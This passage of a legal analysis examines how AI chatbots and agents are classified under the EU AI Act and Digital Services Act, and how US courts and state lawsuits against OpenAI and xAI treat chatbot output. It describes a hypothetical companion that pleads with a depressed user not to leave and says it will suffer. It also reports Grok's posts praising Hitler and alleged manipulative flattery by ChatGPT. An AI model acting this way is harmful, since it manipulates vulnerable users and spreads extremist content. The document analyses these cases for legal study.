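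Small changes to the app would change its class. If the company adds voice calls and the companion infers sadness from the user's tone, it is recognising emotions from biometric data, which is a high-risk use under point 1(c) of Annex III. (The draft guidelines cite point 1(b) when discussing companions, apparently by mistake.) Inferring sadness from what she types does not involve biometric data, but inferring it from the rhythm of her typing does. The Commission has also anticipated some relabelling, so a provider cannot avoid the class by saying that its system detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

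If the company advertises the companion as a treatment for depression, it is probably selling a medical device. Many medical devices need an outside assessment, and an AI system that is itself a device needing one is high-risk under Article 6(1). If a school offers the voice version to its pupils, the emotion recognition is likely illegal, since Article 5 bans it in education except for medical or safety reasons.

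Of the bans, only the one on manipulation could apply to the original text-only app. Suppose the companion pleads with a depressed woman whenever she tries to log off, tells her that it will suffer without her, and keeps her awake every night for months. A regulator could argue that this is a manipulative technique that distorts her decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. The company would answer that she enjoyed the conversations and was free to leave. The result would probably depend on internal evidence, such as records showing that the company tested the pleading and kept it because users stayed longer.

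### General-purpose models and agents

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter in the Act, which the Council and the Parliament added to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act regulates these models separately from the systems that companies build on them, so OpenAI has duties for the models behind ChatGPT and further duties for ChatGPT as a system. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

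The most capable models also fall into a category for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. However, the European Parliament notes that only formal standards would give companies a legal presumption that they comply, and that the Commission has not yet requested such standards for these models.

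The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on how to interpret this requirement, describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in those roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Disputes over whether to call a system a tool or an agent usually concern which company is responsible for it, and seldom which people within that company are.

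The Act does not define an AI agent, and an agent's risk class depends on what it is for. A shopping assistant like Perplexity's would not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list shopping, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. The draft guidelines mention "agentic" systems mainly to stop companies from avoiding high-risk classification by splitting a task among several agents. If several agents work together toward a listed purpose, the Commission assesses them as one system, and an agent with a purely procedural task loses the exemption it would have had alone. For example, a recruitment system would still be high-risk if one agent opened the CVs, another compared them with the job description and a third wrote the rejections.

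### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is also classified under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries and puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", because it responds to users' prompts partly by searching the web.

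From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* gives the maximum fine as 6% of global turnover.

The category fits only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, and point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat window that may not search anything. The designation does not appear to separate the two functions. The Commission did much the same with Snapchat, which it designated for its social network and not for its messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

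If they are right, the search engine category could do more about the harms in the Raine family's suit than the AI Act's high-risk class, which does not mention them. It would not cover a small companion app, however attached its users are, because it applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Google wanted the search engine label in Munich as a defence against liability. OpenAI's designation imposes duties but does not settle whether the company is liable for what ChatGPT writes. The DSA protects services from liability according to whether they merely transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper on ChatGPT under the DSA, notes that the law places search engines in none of these three categories.

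### Whether companies should classify themselves

Under the AI Act, companies make the first decision about their systems' risk class, and they would bear the cost of a stricter one. *Employment Spotlight*, a note for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) for an exemption from the high-risk class, but that the exemption will probably offer limited relief.

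The Act has several checks on providers that decide their own system is not high-risk. Authorities can demand the provider's written assessment at any time, and customers can look up an exempted system in the EU database before they buy it. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Giving misleading answers to an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

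These checks should work reasonably well for hiring software, since an inspector can compare the registered description with the product and check whether it has a column headed "Fit". They are weaker against a provider that decides its system has none of the uses listed in Annex III. That provider is not claiming an exemption, so it has nothing to register and no assessment to show. The authority would have to find the system itself, or hear about it from a competitor or a rejected applicant.

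The draft guidelines make it harder for a company to sell a chatbot for general use and disclaim the uses in Annex III. But this affects only the uses the annex lists, which do not include long conversations with a lonely or suicidal person. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the annex reflects worries about employers, banks and police forces. Although the Commission reviews Annex III every year, Article 7 lets it add new uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding AI companions as a class would probably take new legislation.

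The high-risk class is only one of the protections in EU law. The ban on manipulation already applies, model providers have their own duties, and an injured person can sue under product liability law. But most of these protections apply after something has gone wrong, whereas the provider of a high-risk system must look for dangers before selling it.

Other critics think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and regards the Omnibus changes as more cosmetic than real, a way for the EU to gain time. Both complaints could be right, since the Act may demand too much of a small firm whose program scores CVs and too little of a company whose chatbot talks to a teenager every night. Neither complaint can be tested against enforcement of the high-risk rules for hiring software before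 December 2027, and the Act will generally apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly.

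## Labels in advertising, in court and in experiments

In Europe, a company's marketing helps determine which rules of the AI Act apply to its system. American law has no such general rule, so a company can present the same chatbot as an expert in an advertisement, as unreliable in a defamation case and as protected speech in a case about a death. Courts tolerate more of this inconsistency than an outsider might expect, but state attorneys general have begun to sue companies whose chatbots don't match their advertising.

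### Speech when regulated, a machine when sued

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the political scientist Stanger and the security technologist Schneier argue that the AI industry wants courts to treat AI output as human speech "when expressive rights are at issue" and as the machine's own doing when someone has to take the blame. Social media firms similarly called themselves publishers when they wanted editorial freedom and neutral carriers when they faced liability. But a social media firm could at least point to the person who wrote a post, whereas nobody at an AI company wrote, read or chose a chatbot's sentence before the user saw it.

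Their main remedy is a federal law that would make companies liable for the output of the automated systems they build or deploy, unless a human adopts that output as their own. Courts would then have less need to decide whether a chatbot is a tool or an author, but they would have to decide what counts as adoption. A man who posts a chatbot's false story about his neighbour has adopted it, but he would not have done so just by reading it. It is less clear whether the X users who told Grok to undress people in photographs adopted the images.

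The proposal may also conflict with *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites the Supreme Court's concern that fear of damages "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate". If chatbot output is speech, a law that made companies pay for every false sentence about a politician would be hard to reconcile with that ruling. Stanger and Schneier reply that words no person chose are a product, but courts have yet to settle that question.

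One of the examples repeats the common mistake of attributing the phrase "a separate legal entity" to Air Canada. The example about Google is better. For two decades, Google argued in American courts that its search results were its own opinion, and it won some of those cases. When the solar contractor Wolf River Electric sued over an AI Overview, Google answered that the system had merely summarised the web. The two positions are compatible, because ranking pages expresses a view about which ones are useful and summarising them need not. But if Google can express an opinion through a ranking that no employee checks, it is hard to see why a paragraph written by its AI should count as somebody else's statement.

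### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents is a good test of the accusation because it describes ChatGPT in several ways. According to Stanger and Schneier, OpenAI argued that the claims would restrain protected speech, that it offers ChatGPT "as is" without promising accuracy, and that Adam had circumvented its guardrails. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which begins with "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use". OpenAI also invoked Section 230's protection for other people's content.

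Most of these defences are compatible, though together they seem to make ChatGPT's words protected, unreliable, someone else's and the result of misuse. A publisher can claim free speech protection for a book without promising that it is accurate, as the mushroom guide's publisher more or less did. The phrase "as is" comes from the sale of goods, where it means that the seller makes no implied promise of quality. It limits claims based on the contract but does not by itself excuse carelessness that injures someone.

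A Section 230 defense conflicts with any claim that the output expresses OpenAI's own choices. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to hear the output, as Character Technologies did in Florida.

Stanger and Schneier claim that companies invoke speech rights when sued and treat harm as the machine's own doing. The defences they describe do not include blaming the machine, and OpenAI blamed the user, so the filing supports only the first claim. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, so a company sued there has little reason to try that defence.

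### Contradictory defences

Federal rules let a party state as many defences as it has, even if they contradict each other, and California practice is similar. For example, a man sued over a neighbour's broken lawnmower may plead that he never borrowed it and also that, if he did, it was already broken. The rules allow this because nobody knows at that stage which facts the evidence will support, and a defendant who leaves a defence out of the answer may lose it. A list of defences is therefore poor evidence of what a company believes about its product.

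Under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, a judge can stop a party from contradicting a position it took earlier, but usually only if that position persuaded a court. AI companies have seldom met that condition. Judge Conway did not accept Character Technologies' claim that its output was speech, and no judge has ruled on xAI's claim that Grok's output is speech. Both companies can probably still change their positions, although an opponent may quote the earlier filing.

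In other litigation, OpenAI has described ChatGPT's output in differing ways that a rule against contradiction would miss. *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the company denied defaming the radio host Mark Walters because its warnings that ChatGPT's output was not factual were "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific". In the Florida State University shooting cases, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing, among other things, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

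These positions are consistent, since a chatbot can invent a lawsuit one day and answer accurately the next. OpenAI points to its warnings when the output is false and argues that it was only supplying facts when the output is true. If both arguments always succeeded, the company would be liable for very little that ChatGPT writes, yet each judge sees only one of them. Stanger and Schneier's complaint is stronger in this form than as a charge of inconsistency.

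### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI, now SpaceXAI, apologized under Grok's name and said the posts came from a code update independent of the language model. It said the outdated code, live for 16 hours, had made Grok susceptible to influence from the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Nine months later, in its suit against Colorado, xAI argued that every choice in building Grok was an expressive act and that Grok's output was protected speech.

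xAI could defend itself by pointing out that different layers of a product deserve different labels. FIRE told the Florida court that a language model is both a product and a "transmitter of its developer's expression". There is nothing strange about that combination. A reader whom a loose staple cuts can complain about a magazine as an object, while the articles in it remain speech. In the same way, faulty code around a model could be a software defect even if the model's answers are expression.

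The distinction does not work well for Grok, because the faulty layer consisted partly of written instructions, one of which, by xAI's account, told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In Colorado, xAI treated its choices about such instructions as expression. If xAI is right, the instructions behind the posts were its expression too. xAI could consistently accept this, but it would then be harder to describe the episode as a technical fault.

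xAI only partly blamed the machine for Grok's posts praising Hitler. It traced them to code that it had written and then removed, which is closer to admitting responsibility than saying that the model had acted unpredictably. But the apology in Grok's name presented the chatbot as the wrongdoer. The wording had little legal effect in the United States because praising Hitler is lawful there and xAI was answering its critics, not a court.

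### Advertisements as evidence

Courts may tolerate inconsistent defences, but under consumer protection law they compare what a company told its customers with what it gave them. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought such a case against Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing the company of preying on children. The company's bankruptcy probably does not stop the suit, but it would make any penalty hard to collect.

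Florida sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The 83-page filing contains ten counts, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the theories as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Wilful violations of the trade practices law carry a penalty of up to $10,000 each.

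Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and so harm them. The law covers any good or service, tangible or not, so calling ChatGPT a service does not help OpenAI on these counts. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) itself uses several labels: it calls ChatGPT a product, refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product", and describes "a tool that feigns human compassion". The state has to choose its labels more carefully on its strict liability count, where OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

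*ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that Florida's lawyers begin with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which carries the line "Built with safety in mind". The lawyers respond "Not so" and cite cases in which people who consulted ChatGPT were involved in tragedies, including the Florida State University shooting.

The state then describes OpenAI's advertising. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and another showed it helping a family tamale business with pricing, coding, mechanical faults and staff problems. Social media posts promoted it for managing health care. Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and it cites an international study in which about 45% of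 AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors. That figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it is only rough evidence about ChatGPT.

Some of the quotations are more useful to the state than others. OpenAI can call the line about experts puffery, the legal term for vague boasting that no sensible customer relies on. "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, which the state would have to disprove with internal documents. The missing warnings may be a better argument because of what OpenAI said in Georgia. If the company considers prominent warnings essential to understanding ChatGPT's output, the state can ask why it left them out of the advertisements. OpenAI can answer that users see the warnings in the app before they rely on ChatGPT's answers.

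Suing over advertisements also avoids much of the free speech dispute, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. If the deceptive statement is a slogan that the company's marketing staff wrote, a court does not have to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech.

### Pretending to be human

Florida alleges in one of its deception claims that ChatGPT's output falsely presents it as human-like through first-person pronouns, "emotive language" and similar features. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier told the company to "Stop pretending it's human" when he announced a request for an emergency order in September.

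The claim treats the character label as a false statement of fact, but people who open ChatGPT know that it is a computer program, and OpenAI advertises it as AI. Florida relies on a 2025 Turing test in which people talked with a human and a machine, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. But those people had to guess which partner was the machine, whereas ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to one.

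A narrower claim would be more convincing. A user can know that she is talking to software and still believe that it cares about her or remembers her out of affection. Florida alleges that the memory feature lets ChatGPT simulate a "personal" connection that draws users further in. Encouraging such beliefs could mislead a reasonable person about something important to her, even if she knows the chatbot isn't human. But the free speech problem applies here too, because the state is objecting to how ChatGPT writes.

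### Where the state cases stand

OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, arguing that it raised a question of federal law because the state had cited the federal children's privacy statute. The state's lawyers had anticipated this and written that they were asserting no federal claims. On July 10 they asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return the case, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Dickerson (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had done so. Plaintiffs can also gain from choosing their labels, and Florida's description of its own claims helped it stay in state court.

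*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. No ruling had appeared by early December. If OpenAI's only wrong were overstating the product in its marketing, it could tone down the marketing and leave ChatGPT as it is. To change the product, the state needs its other claims, such as unfair practices, negligence and nuisance.

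The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also concentrate on safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix describe many alleged false assurances, including the company's nonprofit status, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. The pledge and the ratings are easier to test than a slogan because a court can, for example, compare the pledge with how much computing power the company devoted to that research. The states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. With Florida's suit, similar claims are now before nine state courts.

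### The same system as a tool and as an agent

The states assume that descriptions change what people believe about an AI system, and psychologists have tested this. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. The auction house announced that "an artificial intelligence" had created it, although a Paris art collective had selected, printed and sold the image, using code closely based on the work of a young programmer, who received nothing.

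In a first study, roughly 130 people read about how AI art is made and rated how responsible each party was. Those who saw the AI as more human-like than most gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the others. The link was stronger when the story ended with a fine for breaking copyright law than when it ended with a successful auction. But this was only a correlation, and people who think of AI as human-like may differ in other ways.

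The second study, with about 320 people, tested the wording directly. One group read about a tool that a human artist used, and the other about an AI artist that acted by itself and had human-like qualities. Participants rated each party's responsibility and divided $400,000 among the humans, as an award or a fine. The table shows the effect of the agent description in standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

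| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Up 0.29 | Not included |
| The artist who used the system | Down 0.38 | Down 0.60 |
| The technologist who created the algorithm | Up 0.35 | Up 0.49 |
| The curator who chose the picture | No clear change | No clear change |
| The people whose work trained the system | No clear change | No clear change |

Epstein and colleagues found that human-like language moved responsibility from the person using an AI system to the person who had built it, with some going to the AI. The results do not support the common worry that such language relieves everyone behind the system of responsibility. Under both descriptions, participants held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the people whose work had trained the system. The description's effect on the responsibility assigned to the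 AI, the artist or the technologist did not differ significantly between good and bad outcomes.

The findings may not apply more widely, because the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the stories concerned one method of making pictures. In the agent story, the AI also acted more independently and the language was more human-like, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a label from the effect of what the system does. That distinction matters most to a court.

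Research on cars suggests something similar. Epstein and colleagues describe a driving simulator experiment in which Adam Waytz and two co-authors found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. In another study, people thought it more acceptable for a self-driving car than for a human driver to harm a pedestrian, because they held the car responsible.

### Jurors and judges

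These experiments are most relevant to jurors, who are ordinary people and in many states divide fault among the parties by percentage, much as the participants divided the money. If the results carried over, a vendor would do better with a jury by calling its system a tool, while the customer who used it would do better by calling it an agent. A company that sells its software as a digital employee would therefore be encouraging jurors to blame it rather than the customer.

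The prediction is less clear for a company that both builds and runs its chatbot, as OpenAI does. If jurors shifted blame from the system's user to its maker, the same company would still be responsible. If they blamed the AI itself, they could not record that on a verdict form, because software is not a legal person. The participants also spent only a few minutes on a short story, while jurors hear both sides describe the system, often for weeks, and then argue about it with one another, which may weaken the effect of any single word.

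The experiments are much weaker evidence of how judges apply a statute. Epstein and colleagues studied public opinion about who deserves credit and did not ask anyone to interpret a legal term. They also warn that such opinion should not translate directly into policy. A survey of public opinion on shopping assistants would not have changed how the Ninth Circuit read the word "whoever" in Perplexity's case. Framing can affect judges too, but an experiment on them would have to include the statute, the precedents and the requirement to give written reasons that an appeals court can review.

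Legislators work with fewer constraints, and descriptions may influence them more. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies, argues that comparisons shape policy from the early stage when officials are deciding what kind of problem AI poses. His evidence comes mostly from past disputes over technology, so it shows that people fought over the words more clearly than it shows how much the words mattered.

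Unlike the other legal tests, deception law depends on what a reasonable consumer would believe, and lawyers already use consumer surveys in false advertising cases. An experiment could therefore bear directly on Florida's claim about first-person pronouns. Researchers could show one group of consumers the ordinary ChatGPT and another group a version that never writes "I" or expresses feelings, then ask both groups whether the system cares about them and how far they would trust its advice. If the two groups gave the same answers, the state would have trouble showing that the pronouns mislead anyone.
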